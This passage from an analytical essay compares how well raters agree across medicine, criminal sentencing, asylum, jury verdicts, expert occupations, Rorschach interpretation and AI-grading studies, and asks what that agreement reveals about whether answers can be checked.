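Finally, no physician graded the same case twice, so the residual mixes pattern noise with occasion noise in unknown proportions. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise could make up 20–40% of the residual, based on the pathologists' 53% self-agreement on atypia. That is a guess from the hardest category of a very different task. An estimate based on the same pathologists' 92% self-agreement on invasive cancer would be much lower. The researchers rightly put a repeat test at the top of their list of further work.

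In the other test still to be done, some physicians would get the missing facts, and all the physicians would judge the same replies against the same criteria.

### Do model graders agree with clinicians better than clinicians do?

OpenAI reported that its GPT-4.1 model, since superseded, agreed with the HealthBench physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. In *MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) had 20 clinicians rate AI replies for accuracy, completeness and clarity, with at least two clinicians for each of 56 replies, and had three models rate the same replies. The intraclass correlation was 0.47 between the models and the clinicians, and 0.43 between clinicians. Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models reflect clinicians' judgment well enough to stand in for them.

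The two figures aren't directly comparable. The 0.47 compares the average rating from three models with the average rating from the clinicians who rated a reply, while the 0.43 compares individual clinicians in pairs. Averages are less noisy than individual ratings, so they should agree better.

Bedi and colleagues used a version of the ICC that describes the average of the two sets of ratings being compared. By the Spearman–Brown formula, their 0.43 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.27 between two clinicians. If they had compared one more clinician with the average of two others, their ICC would have been about 0.51. With the average of two more clinicians, it would have been about 0.60. By this rough estimate, the three models together agreed with the clinicians slightly less well than one additional clinician would have.

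BERTScore, a formula that measures how similar a reply's wording is to a reference answer, reached 0.44, also just above the figure for clinicians. Few people would take this to mean that the formula understands medicine as well as a clinician does.

These differences are all uncertain. The plausible range is 0.10 to 0.69 for the models and 0.30 to 0.59 for the clinicians, and a pair of clinicians needed only two replies in common to count toward the average. The models did better than the clinicians on answers to patients' questions (0.63 against 0.52) and worse on notes of medical visits (0.31 against 0.46), but chance could explain both gaps because there were only 25 replies of the first kind and 31 of the second.

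Borgohain and Mariathas instead propose that models appear to have an advantage because they are more self-consistent than people. They also compare the clinicians' 0.43 with their own 2.4% for physicians and suggest that rating scales may reveal more structure than yes/no judgments. But these numbers measure nearly opposite things, since the 0.43 reflects how much ratings depend on the reply and the 2.4% reflects how much they depend on who is judging. HealthBench's closest counterpart to the 0.27 correlation between two MedHELM clinicians is its kappa of about 0.38, so the yes/no judgments, if anything, produced better agreement.

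## Discretion and binding rules, as measured among judges

A later test can sometimes show that a clinician's diagnosis was wrong, because the diagnosis has no effect on what disease the patient has. A court's ruling takes effect whether or not it is right. If a judge sentences someone to ten years in prison, no test can show whether it should have been six.

The losing side can often appeal, but an appeal replaces one opinion with another that carries more authority. Robert Jackson, a US Supreme Court justice, said in 1953 that if there were a court above his own, it would reverse many of his court's reversals. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart compared a final court to the scorer in a game, whose ruling is final even if it is wrong under the scoring rule. On some legal questions, such as whether a party filed a document within 30 days, anyone can check the ruling against the rule. On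 many others, including the length of a sentence, the rule leaves much to the judge's discretion.

### Fifty judges and the same files

In 1974 the federal trial judges of New York, Connecticut and Vermont tested how much a sentence depends on the judge. Fifty judges received identical presentence reports, which probation officers prepare on a defendant's crime and background (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974, *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*). Twenty of the reports were real, with names and other details changed, and the organizers chose them to represent the judges' ordinary work. The table shows the sentences in five of these cases, excluding fines.

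| Offense | Most severe | Median | Least severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionate lending and tax offenses | 20 years | 10 years | 3 years |
| Bank robbery | 18 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| False tax returns | 3 years | 1 year | 3 months |
| Transporting stolen securities | 3 years | probation | probation |
| Postal embezzlement | 1 year | 2 months | probation |

In the extortion case, twelve judges gave 15 years or more and another twelve gave 8 years or less, so a few eccentric judges can't account for the spread. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison at all.

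The judges did largely agree about which crimes were more serious. The most lenient sentence for the extortionist was three times as long as the harshest for the embezzler. Because the cases differ so much, an intraclass correlation calculated over all 20 cases could be fairly high even though the same defendant could be sentenced to 3 years or 20 years, depending on the judge.

Partridge and Eldridge tested whether the disagreement came from some judges being harsher than others, which is level noise, by ranking the judges' sentences in 13 of the cases. Of the 50 judges, 29 had an average rank within three places of the middle, but 26 of those 29 were among the ten harshest judges in at least one case and among the ten most lenient in another. The published averages imply a correlation of only about 0.1 between a judge's ranks in any two cases. Level noise was therefore about a tenth of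 the variation in ranks, and the rest was pattern noise or occasion noise.

No judge sentenced the same file twice, so the study can't show how much of that remainder would have persisted. Partridge and Eldridge point out that each judge might have had a rational and consistent explanation for their own sentences, though the explanations would have had to differ from judge to judge.

Partridge and Eldridge used ten more files to test some possible explanations. In one case, half the judges saw a defendant whose earlier arrests had led to a jail term and probation, and half saw one whose arrests had mostly ended in dismissal. The record clearly mattered, since 9 of the 23 sentences in the first group were harsher than any in the second, but sentences within each group still varied widely. In another case, where the defendant had gone to trial, 19 judges said they would have been more lenient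 after a guilty plea and 24 said they would have changed nothing. Partridge and Eldridge concluded that settling such disagreements would hardly narrow the range of sentences.

Some of the spread came from information the exercise left out. Judges asked for more information in 34 of 972 responses on the first 20 cases, and the rankings exclude those responses. The exercise also didn't tell judges how to allow for parole. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) cites a reanalysis that attributed much of the apparent difference to judges' assumptions about how long a prisoner would actually serve. Parole is a less convincing explanation for disagreements over whether to impose prison or probation.

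The judges also knew that no real person would serve these sentences, and a few of the sentences were unlawful, which suggests some judges took less care than usual. Partridge and Eldridge thought this exaggerated the disagreement only slightly, because experienced judges differed just as much in familiar kinds of cases.

### The sentencing guidelines

Concern about such differences led Congress to pass the Sentencing Reform Act in 1984. The act created a commission to write guidelines, which took effect in November 1987. The guidelines were a grid of 258 boxes, with the seriousness of the offense along one side and the defendant's criminal record along the other. Each box gave a range of sentences, with the top 25% above the bottom. The ranges were binding, and judges could depart from them only for limited reasons. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Booker* that the guidelines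 were only advisory, so judges could set them aside, and two decisions in 2007 gave judges still more freedom.

Anderson and colleagues measured the first change by using the random assignment of cases in many courts. Over hundreds of cases, the judges in one office should receive a similar mix of defendants, so a lasting difference in their average sentences must come from the judges. The researchers compared the same judges before and after the guidelines. The expected gap between two judges' average sentences fell from 17% (4.9 months) in 1986–87 to 11% (3.9 months) in 1988–93. The gap in months shrank proportionally less because sentences had grown longer; the figures imply that the average rose from about 29 months to about 35.

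Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, made the same kind of comparison for the second change, using data on more than 600,000 defendants sentenced from 2000 to 2009. A judge one standard deviation harsher than average added 2.6 months to a defendant's sentence before *Booker* and 5.3 months after the 2007 decisions. If judges' averages follow a bell curve, the expected gap between two randomly chosen judges rose from about 2.9 months to 6.0. These numbers are only loosely comparable with the earlier ones, partly because Anderson and colleagues counted acquittals and dismissed cases as sentences of zero.

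Both studies compare averages, so they detect only level noise. Suppose one judge gives every thief two years and every drug dealer six, while a colleague does the reverse. If they see equal numbers of each, both average four years, and comparing their averages shows no difference, although every defendant's sentence depended on the judge. This helps explain why a third study, which Yang cites, found that the judge accounted for only 2.3% of the variation in sentences before the guidelines and 1.2% under them. In the 1974 experiment, where level noise was also small, judges differed by many years on the same file.

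### What agreement under a rule shows

The guidelines made part of a judge's work much easier to check. Once the offense level and criminal record are settled, anyone can find the right box and see whether the sentence falls within its range. Two judges who use the same box can't give sentences that differ by more than 25%, whatever they think of the defendant.

Their agreement is then evidence that they followed the rule, but very little evidence that the sentence is just. A law that gave every convicted person five years would produce perfect agreement. The guidelines set much longer sentences for crack cocaine than for the same amount of powdered cocaine. Agreement among judges who applied them faithfully was no evidence that crack dealers deserved the longer sentences. In *Kimbrough v. United States*, one of the 2007 decisions, the Supreme Court allowed judges to reject this policy.

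Measuring agreement with the rule's own categories makes the problem worse. In 1991 the commission compared sentences from before and after the guidelines, grouping cases by the factors the guidelines treat as relevant, and reported that disparity had fallen. Anderson and colleagues object that this only showed that sentences under the guidelines were more likely to follow them. If two defendants differed in a morally important way that was not among those factors, the study would have counted different sentences for them as disparity.

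Almost two decades of mandatory sentencing from one grid doesn't seem to have persuaded many judges that its answers were right. If it had, they could have kept using the grid after 2005, and the gap between them would have stayed small. In a 2010 survey that Yang cites, 75% of district judges said the advisory system best served the purposes of sentencing, and only 3% preferred the mandatory one. Judges' views are probably only part of the explanation for the wider gap, since Yang also traces some of the differences to prosecutors, who decide whether to bring charges that carry a mandatory minimum sentence.

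Judges who have to follow the charges can agree perfectly while a defendant's sentence still depends on which prosecutor handled the case. Anderson and colleagues give the example of one prosecutor whose charges carry a ten-year minimum and another who would charge the same person in a way that leads to five years.

Even so, agreement between judges is valuable in itself, which is usually not true of agreement between annotators. If two people commit the same crime and one serves twice as long because they were randomly assigned to different judges, that is unfair even if nobody knows the right sentence. A rule that narrows the gap can make sentencing fairer in one respect without bringing any sentence closer to what the defendant deserves.

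### Asylum

Immigration judges have no grid to follow when they decide asylum cases. To grant asylum, they must be convinced that the applicant would face persecution at home for a reason such as religion or political opinion. That judgment is partly a factual prediction, but the outcome rarely becomes known. If a judge grants asylum, the applicant stays, and nobody learns what would have happened at home.

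The best-known study of these decisions, *Refugee Roulette* (Schoenholtz, Ramji-Nogales and Schrag, 2007), found that the chance of winning depended strongly on whether the applicant had a lawyer, and also on the judge's gender and previous work. *To Be Chinese in Orlando*, a magazine report on the study in *Reason*, gives success rates of 54% in San Francisco and 12% in Atlanta for 2000 to 2004. It notes that some of the difference may come from the applicants' nationalities. Comparing judges within one court is more informative because a clerk often assigns the cases at random, as *Refugee Roulette* describes.

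Judges in the same court still differ greatly in how often they grant asylum. *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), by TRAC, a research project that collects government records, covers six years of decisions up to August 2025. In San Francisco, one judge granted asylum in 4.8% of cases and another in 97.1%. In New York City, judges' rates ran from 2.6% to 92.4%.

If the two San Francisco judges had comparable cases, they would have decided at least 92 in every 100 differently. If each claim also has one right answer, their average accuracy was at most 54%, by the earlier formula for two raters. However, these judges are the extremes of a large court, and their cases may not have been comparable. Some judges mostly see people in detention, and judges who served in different years worked under different policies.

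Since then, the judges' decisions have become far more alike. They granted asylum in 38.2% of cases in August 2024 and 5.5% in June 2026, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026). Two judges deciding at random at those rates would have agreed on 53% of cases in 2024 and 90% in 2026. A higher agreement rate would therefore not be evidence that judges had become better at recognizing who was in danger.

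The administration's authority over immigration judges, whom the attorney general appoints, probably explains much of the change. *How Trump reshaped immigration court to crush asylum*, in the Washington Examiner, reports that the administration removed judges who had granted asylum often. In fiscal years 2025 and 2026, 279 judges resigned or lost their jobs, equal to 38% of those employed at the end of 2024. Of the 130 judges who stayed and decided cases throughout 2021 to 2026, three-quarters denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, by an average of 33 percentage points. TRAC's data can't show how much of this increase came from pressure on judges and how much from new policies or different cases.

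Schoenholtz and colleagues decided against recommending quotas and proposed better training and stronger appeals instead. A calculation supports their decision on quotas. Two judges who each had to grant 40% of claims could still disagree on 80% of cases if they chose entirely different people. Stephen Legomsky, an immigration law scholar who analyzed the study's implications, also warned against drastic responses. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, he argues that some inconsistency may have to be accepted.

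### Judges and juries

Criminal trials provide a different comparison, because a judge and a jury hear the same case. *The American Jury* (Kalven and Zeisel, 1966) covers 3,576 trials from the 1950s in which the judge reported the verdict they would have given. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated the comparison with 318 trials from four US courts. This time the judges recorded their verdict before they heard the jury's. Both analyses count hung juries as half convictions and half acquittals.

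| | Kalven and Zeisel, 1950s | Eisenberg and colleagues, 2000–01 |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 19% | 19% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 3% | 6% |
| Total agreement | 78% | 75% |

The results are very similar after almost half a century, but both totals are high in large part because convictions are so common. Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, left out the trials with no verdict and calculated that judge and jury would agree 62% of the time by chance. Kappa was 0.47 for the older trials and 0.38 for the newer ones.

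Disagreement was concentrated in borderline cases, as with fingerprints. In a subset of the older trials, judge and jury agreed in 91% of cases where the judge considered the evidence clear and 59% of cases where the judge considered it close.

When judges and juries disagreed, the judges also tended to favor conviction. In cases where the judges in the newer study rated the evidence as middling, they would have convicted 35 defendants whom the jury acquitted, and acquitted only 10 whom the jury convicted. Using the jurors' ratings of the evidence instead gives almost the same numbers, 37 and 10. Eisenberg and colleagues conclude that judges need less evidence to convict than juries do.

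If so, judge and jury may see the evidence the same way and still reach different verdicts. The law requires proof "beyond a reasonable doubt" but doesn't define how much doubt is reasonable. Asking people for a number doesn't settle this. In an older survey that Eisenberg and colleagues cite, judges on average wanted an 89% probability of guilt and jurors 79%, which would make juries harsher than judges. *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) re-examines another explanation, Kalven and Zeisel's view that jurors feel free to act on values the law leaves out when the evidence is close.

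Spencer also uses the earlier formula for independent errors. It implies that juries are right 87% of the time in the newer trials, where agreement was 77%, and 89% of the time in the older ones. Spencer thinks both figures are probably too high, because judge and jury hear the same evidence, which can mislead both.

It is also unclear what a "right" verdict means here. Spencer distinguishes a verdict that correctly applies the standard of proof from one that matches what the defendant actually did. If a guilty person is tried on very little evidence, the first definition requires an acquittal and the second a conviction. The formula gives 87% under either definition because it uses only agreement. DNA can occasionally show who committed a crime, but there is no laboratory test for whether a juror's doubt was reasonable.

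### Do hard cases have right answers?

Hart and Ronald Dworkin, another legal philosopher, disagreed about whether the law contains an answer when competent judges can't agree on one.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart describes a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly applies to a car, but its wording doesn't settle whether it applies to roller skates or a toy car. Hart argues that such gaps are unavoidable, because people who write rules can't foresee every situation and haven't decided what they would want in the others. In these cases the judge has discretion. Earlier decisions and the rule's purpose still guide the choice, but the judge is making a small piece of new law.

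Dworkin's best-known counterexample is *Riggs v. Palmer*, which a New York court decided in 1889. A young man had murdered his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, and two of the seven judges would have let him inherit. The other five refused, relying on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin argues that such principles are part of the law, so the law extends beyond the written rules. In his view, the right answer follows from the best overall justification of the statutes, precedents and principles. He adds that if judges made new law instead, the losing side would suffer under a rule that didn't exist when it acted.

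Hart thinks at least one judge has made a mistake when judges disagree about a car in the park, but that they may all have understood the law correctly when they disagree about roller skates, which comes close to faultless disagreement. Dworkin thinks at least one judge is wrong in both cases, even if nobody can ever prove which. He distinguishes being unsure of the answer from there being no answer, and insists that anyone who claims there is no answer needs a separate argument for it.

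Voting records can't decide between Hart and Dworkin, because they disagree about what makes a ruling correct, and neither theory predicts how often judges will agree. Suppose the seven judges in *Riggs* had all the facts, heard one another's arguments and would have voted the same way a year later. Hart could say that the law left them a choice, and Dworkin could say that two of them had misjudged what the law required. If all seven had agreed, Hart could attribute it to similar training and values, and Dworkin could still say that all seven were wrong.

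Sentencing is a harder case for Dworkin, since a statute that allows anything up to 20 years seems to leave the choice to the judge. He discusses this kind of situation using the example of a sergeant picking men for a patrol. If the order is to take the five most experienced, the sergeant needs judgment but can choose wrongly. If the order is to take any five, no choice violates it. Hart's view suggests that a judge with an open range is often in the same position as a sergeant told to take any five. A follower of Dworkin could reply that the judge still has to treat like cases alike, which makes some sentences within the range wrong.

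## Ranking fields by how well their raters agree

Most fields that rely on expert judgment have published some figure for agreement, so one could rank the fields by those figures. In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau sorted occupations by how well their experts perform. He put weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges in the good group, and court judges, clinical psychologists and stockbrokers in the poor group.

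Shanteau returned to the subject in 2001 with figures for agreement. They are correlations, and they come from separate studies of each occupation.

| Occupation | Correlation between two experts | Correlation with one's own earlier judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasters | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Auditors | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Livestock judges | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Clinical psychologists | 0.40 | 0.44 |
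| Stockbrokers | 0.32 | under 0.40 |

The occupations at the two ends of this ranking make predictions that are about equally easy to check, so the ranking doesn't measure checkability. Anyone can check a rain forecast the next day and a share price forecast a year later. Stockbrokers probably disagree because the information they have is a poor guide to future prices. Agreement between forecasters therefore depends on how far today's evidence points to an answer, which is separate from whether anyone can check the answer later.

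The last column shows a difference between two occupations that otherwise look similar. Livestock judges repeat their own scores almost perfectly but correlate with each other at only 0.50, so most of their disagreement comes from lasting differences between judges, such as how much weight each gives to muscle. Clinical psychologists match their own earlier judgments hardly better than they match a colleague's, so giving them all the same standard would remove little of their disagreement.

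Other collections of figures give a different order. Broomell and Budescu cite correlations between experts of 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. Shared information is a more likely explanation than checkability for the high agreement in sports forecasting, since the forecasters all read the same team news. If agreement measured checkability, the results of games would be easier to check than a set of accounts.

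### Tasks that allow experts to learn

Shanteau attributed the differences in performance to the tasks rather than the people. Experts tend to do well when they judge objects rather than behavior, when what they judge doesn't change, and when similar problems recur. They also do better when they can break a problem into parts, use decision aids and find out whether they were right. Soil scientists have most of these advantages, while parole officers have few. Shanteau added that a field can move from the poor group to the good one as it develops.

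The list also includes agreement among experts about what they are looking at, so a ranking by agreement can't count as independent support for the list. Shanteau did not regard disagreement as proof of incompetence. He thought researchers were too quick to be puzzled by it, when scholars have long considered it a necessary part of their work.

In 2009, Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict outcomes, and the expert must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Both had expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent decades documenting errors in expert judgment, while Klein had studied firefighters who made good decisions in seconds.

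A regular environment can still involve a good deal of luck. Poker players can learn which hands tend to win, although good hands sometimes lose. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who believed he could tell which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so infected the ones he had picked out.

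Neither condition involves agreement. Experts should come to agree if they learn from good feedback in a regular environment, but also if they learn the same doctrine from the same teachers. For example, students trained by the typhoid physician might well have picked out the same patients.

Feedback is a better guide to checkability than regularity, because experts can't receive feedback unless someone finds out the right answer. Regularity is a better guide to whether experts can be right in advance. For example, last week's lottery numbers are public, but practice wouldn't have helped anyone predict them.

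### Scoring experts by their consistency

Shanteau and a colleague, David Weiss, also wanted a way to assess individual experts without an answer key and without comparing them with one another. They reasoned that an expert should give different answers to different items and the same answer to the same item. The Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau (CWS) index combines the two:

CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

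The calculation requires a rater to score every item at least twice. Discrimination is the mean square between items, which grows as the items' average scores spread out. Inconsistency is the mean square within items, which grows as the rater's repeated scores for the same item differ more.

Suppose two teachers each score four essays twice. One reads them carefully. The other scores them by length and slips once.

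| | Scores for the four essays | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reader | 5 and 6, 3 and 4, 8 and 7, 6 and 5 | 5.33 | 0.50 | 10.7 |
| Scorer by length | 2 and 2, 4 and 4, 6 and 6, 8 and 7 | 11.46 | 0.125 | 91.7 |

The careful reader's averages are 5.5, 3.5, 7.5 and 5.5, with an overall average of 5.5. Their squared distances from that overall average add up to 8. Multiplying by the two scores per essay and dividing by 3, one less than the number of essays, gives a discrimination of 5.33. Her two scores for each essay differ by one point, so the inconsistency is 0.50. The teacher who looks only at length gets an index more than eight times as high as hers by the same steps.

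A second teacher who also scored by length would agree with the first almost perfectly, so comparing their scores would not reveal that they scored by length. Weiss and Shanteau accept that a high index doesn't prove expertise. They claim only that people who do a task well will have a high index.

CWS is also only a measure of a rater's self-agreement on another scale. With two scores per item, the intraclass correlation (ICC) between a rater's first and second scores is (CWS − 1)/(CWS + 1), which is 0.83 for the careful reader and 0.98 for her colleague. A restricted range of items therefore lowers CWS, as it lowers any ICC.

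The index has still been useful for comparing people on the same items. In a 2005 study of simulated air traffic control, Shanteau and colleagues found that the index fell as they added planes. It also kept rising with training after the number of accidents had stopped falling. Weiss and colleagues later tried it on mental arithmetic and golf putting, where accuracy is easy to measure. People with a higher index tended to be more accurate, but the relationship was only moderate. Closeness to the group's average answer predicted accuracy better, as one would expect on tasks that most participants could do.

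### One task, many subjects

A comparison between fields means more if the task stays the same and only the subject changes. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had AI systems write long reports on research questions from many subjects. For each of 5,651 pairs of reports on the same question, three raters each chose the report they preferred. The raters came from a pool of 16 people, all with at least a master's degree. Two raters agreed 71.4% of the time on average, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs.

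The display showed the two reports in random order, so chance agreement is about 50% and kappa is about twice the agreement rate minus one. Adding one to a topic's published kappa and halving the result gives its approximate agreement rate.

| Topic | Kappa | Implied agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Law and regulation | 0.503 | 75% |
| Science and technology | 0.476 | 74% |
| Daily life | 0.371 | 69% |
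| Arts | 0.348 | 67% |
| All topics | 0.428 | 71% |

Lv and colleagues describe law and science as more verifiable, and the arts and daily life as inherently subjective. The ranking by rater agreement fits that description, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference between law and the arts. The overall kappa is uncertain by about ±0.016, so the kappa for a topic with only 300 pairs would be uncertain by roughly ±0.07. But the difference is only about eight extra agreements in 100, and the paper gives figures for just four of at least eleven topics.

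Even this difference is hard to interpret because of how the researchers chose the reports. Before the experts saw the reports, human reviewers and a language model discarded those with evident factual errors, muddled citations or shallow reasoning. They kept only the two best reports for each question, because pairs with an obvious winner would be less useful for training. This narrowed the range of quality and removed much of what anyone could check. If one legal report relied on a repealed law and the other didn't, experts would probably agree on which was better, but the report with the mistake should have been discarded before they saw it.

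The raters were therefore mostly choosing between two sound reports for their coverage, usefulness and organization, so a kappa of 0.503 is weak evidence of how well lawyers could check a legal claim. The filter may also have worked better in some subjects than in others. If it left more pairs of unequal quality in law than in the arts, that alone would give law a higher kappa.

A question's topic is also a poor guide to whether it has a factual answer. One of the questions is which breed of cat probably inspired the Cheshire Cat in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, and what eye colors go with the breed's various coats. The book belongs to literature, but the breed's eye colors are a matter of fact. A question about what inheritance law ought to be would count as law but have no factual answer.

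Finally, the researchers took sensible steps to produce clean training data, but these steps make the agreement partly a measure of how well the experts learned the researchers' preferences. The experts had to match at least 80% of the researchers' choices on 20 practice pairs before they could begin, and anyone who later fell below 80% on hidden test pairs had to retrain. The instructions also specified which criteria took priority when they conflicted. The researchers reviewed any batch with a kappa below 0.4, which could have affected the arts more than law.

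*Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026) found a very different order of subjects in TED talks. The researchers asked 24 students of linguistics and translation whether each sentence in 22 talks, two on each of 11 subjects, expressed an evaluation, such as a feeling or a moral judgment. Agreement was highest for education, entertainment, politics and technology, all with a kappa of at least 0.51. It was lowest for history and psychology, followed by medicine and business.

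The students were deciding whether sentences like "We have knowledge" contained an evaluation, not judging medical claims. Whether a sentence contains an evaluation is no more checkable in a talk about technology than in one about history, so the students' agreement doesn't show that politics is easier to check than medicine.

The order is unreliable even as a ranking of talks, because different students worked on each subject. A low kappa for psychology could mean that the talks were difficult or that those students were tired or less fluent in English. Imamovic and colleagues say that the choice of students affected the results. Lv and colleagues rotated their experts across questions, which largely avoids this problem.

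An experienced linguist also labelled 40 sentences from each subject. Entertainment had some of the highest agreement between the students, but some of the lowest once the researchers added the linguist's answers. The students seem to have shared an idea of what counts as an evaluation that differed from the linguist's. Their agreement alone did not reveal this difference, though with only one linguist, either side could have been mistaken.

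### Two questions about the same work

A better comparison keeps the raters and the items the same and changes only the question. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that carry out tasks on websites, such as booking a table. Two people reviewed the recorded steps of 103 attempts. For each attempt, they both judged the outcome (whether a reasonable user would consider the task done) and the process (whether the agent had worked well given the obstacles it met). An agent that did everything right until it reached a page that required a password could pass on process but fail on outcome.

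| Question | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome, yes or no | 79.6% | 0.57 |
| Process, yes or no | 72.8% | 0.45 |
| Process, from a detailed score with a pass mark of 0.8 | 68.9% | 0.36 |

We would expect this difference if outcomes are easier to check. But the raters disagreed about 21 outcomes and 28 processes, and a difference of seven tasks could be due to chance. Rosset and colleagues conclude that judging process is inherently more subjective. It also takes more work, because a rater has to follow every step and decide how much credit each deserves, so there are more chances to make a mistake.

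The raters then saw a model grader's verdict and reasoning, and could revise their judgments. They changed 16.6% of their outcome judgments, nearly always from success to failure, after the grader pointed out something they had missed. Disagreements about outcomes fell from 21 to 18, while disagreements about process stayed at 28. This gives some support to the idea that outcomes are more checkable than process, since evidence in the recordings settled some of the disputes about outcomes. However, the raters may also have deferred to the grader.

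Judging an outcome involves some discretion too. If a user asks an agent to book a table through one site and it uses another, whether the task is done depends on what the user cared about. The researchers told raters to go by the user's main aim, which probably raised agreement.

The contrast is much larger among model graders. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from misquoted sources to wrong signs in equations. AI systems then reviewed the papers. One panel of three model graders used a list of the planted errors to decide whether each review had caught them. Another panel of three decided whether each complaint in the reviews of the unaltered papers was justified. The table gives the correlations between pairs of graders.

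| Question for the panel | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Did the review catch this planted error? | 0.90–0.91 | 0.90–0.93 |
| Is this complaint about an unaltered paper justified? | 0.32–0.58 | 0.37–0.53 |

The two panels shared two of their three models. The panel with the lower agreement could read the whole paper, so a lack of information is an unlikely explanation. Zubeldia and colleagues point to the list as the reason, because it let models answer the first question by looking up the answer. They also used software to check complaints about numbers and equations, so the panel received only general complaints, which had no such check.

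The graders agreed closely about whether a review had mentioned a planted error because they only had to check it against a list. The errors could still be hard to find without that list. The best AI reviewer caught 71% of them in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning, and in astrophysics all but one of the twelve systems missed at least 73% of the altered citations.

High agreement also didn't rule out a shared error. One of the researchers repeated the panel's work on a single paper and agreed with it on 127 of 132 decisions. In all five disagreements, the panel had given credit to a review that the researcher thought didn't deserve it. The sample is small, but it suggests the graders were slightly too generous.

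### Reliable readings of inkblots

A field can also rank high on agreement while its experts dispute whether its answers mean anything. In the Rorschach test, people say what they see in ten inkblots, and clinicians score the responses by detailed rules and then interpret the scores. Meyer, Mihura and Smith tested agreement on the interpretations in *The Interclinician Reliability of Rorschach Interpretation in Four Data Sets* (2005). Clinicians received the scores of 55 psychiatric inpatients and rated 29 statements about each patient, on matters such as loneliness and suicide risk.

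The three researchers' ratings correlated at 0.79 on single statements and 0.88 on scales that combined several statements. For eight practicing clinicians, the figures were 0.68 and 0.82. In Shanteau's table, a correlation of 0.82 would put Rorschach interpretation above auditing.

The clinicians never met the patients. They interpreted a page of scores, so they would agree if they had learned the same system for doing so. Agreement was highest, at 0.96, on whether a patient felt lonely and wanted to be close to other people. That figure shows that the clinicians read the scores in the same way, but not whether the patients were actually lonely.

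Meyer and colleagues compared each clinician's ratings with the average of other clinicians' ratings, which psychologists call a "true score". They warn that "true" here means consistent: "It does not mean accurate, correct, or valid."

Critics of the Rorschach test, including Scott Lilienfeld, James Wood and Howard Garb, argued in 2000 that there was no good evidence that most of its scores measure what clinicians think they do. In 2013 Mihura, Meyer and two colleagues reviewed the research and found good support for scores related to distorted perception and disordered thinking, but little or none for some others. Several of the critics accepted the favorable part of that finding. Both sides relied on comparisons with outside evidence, such as psychiatric diagnoses, and no level of agreement between clinicians could have settled the dispute.

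Even within the test, ranking the scales by agreement would have put the best-supported one last. The eight clinicians agreed least (0.75) on that scale, which covers distorted perception and disordered thinking, and most (0.88) on the scale for general distress. With only five scales, though, this may mean little.

The same data show how much a published figure depends on the analysis. For the eight clinicians' ratings on the combined scales, the average correlation was 0.82. An ICC that ignored constant differences in harshness was 0.79, and one that counted them was 0.67. When the researchers shuffled the same ratings so that the "first rater" and "second rater" were different clinicians for different patients, the correlation fell to 0.64. Differences of this size could move a field several places in a ranking.

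### What a fair comparison would need

To compare two fields fairly, researchers would have to collect answers in the same form and use the same statistic. The raters of computer-use agents had a kappa of 0.45 when they judged process directly and 0.36 when the researchers converted their detailed scores into a pass or fail. If one field had used direct judgments and another had used converted scores, that difference in form would have produced a gap between their kappas.

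To rank fields by rater agreement, researchers would have to use the same rule in each field to choose items that represent its ordinary questions. They could take a random sample of last year's cases, for example. It would not work to compare disputed cases from one field with routine cases from another, or to use a sample from which someone had already removed the errors. Researchers would also have to report how common each answer was, because kappa depends on it.

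Comparable expertise is the hardest condition to meet. Ten years of practice may teach a weather forecaster a great deal and a stockbroker very little, since only the forecaster works in an environment with regular patterns. Testing competence would be better than counting years, but a field without an answer key may have nothing to base a test on. At most, researchers can choose people with similar standing in their fields and say how they chose them.

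The raters would have to work separately, without being trained to match one person's answers. Some would judge the same items again after enough time to forget them, so that the researchers could tell unstable judgments from lasting differences between raters. Shanteau's figures are unusual in including such repeat judgments.

Researchers would also need to check a sample of items against outside evidence, such as a laboratory test, a later outcome or a search of the records. The sample should include items on which everyone agreed, because errors shared by every rater appear only there. A small sample can be enough. If raters are right on 85% of 50 checked items, the uncertainty is about ten percentage points either way, which is narrow enough to distinguish good raters from people who are guessing. The most informative result would be finding that nobody can name a check that would count.

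Suppose five building inspectors look at photographs of 200 timber beams and say whether each beam is rotten inside. Five design teachers look at 200 posters and say whether each one is elegant. In both groups, half the answers are yes.

| | Rotten beams | Elegant posters |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two raters | 75% | 75% |
| Kappa | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Self-agreement after two months | 76% | 96% |
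| Outside check | sawing open 40 beams | none that anyone can name |
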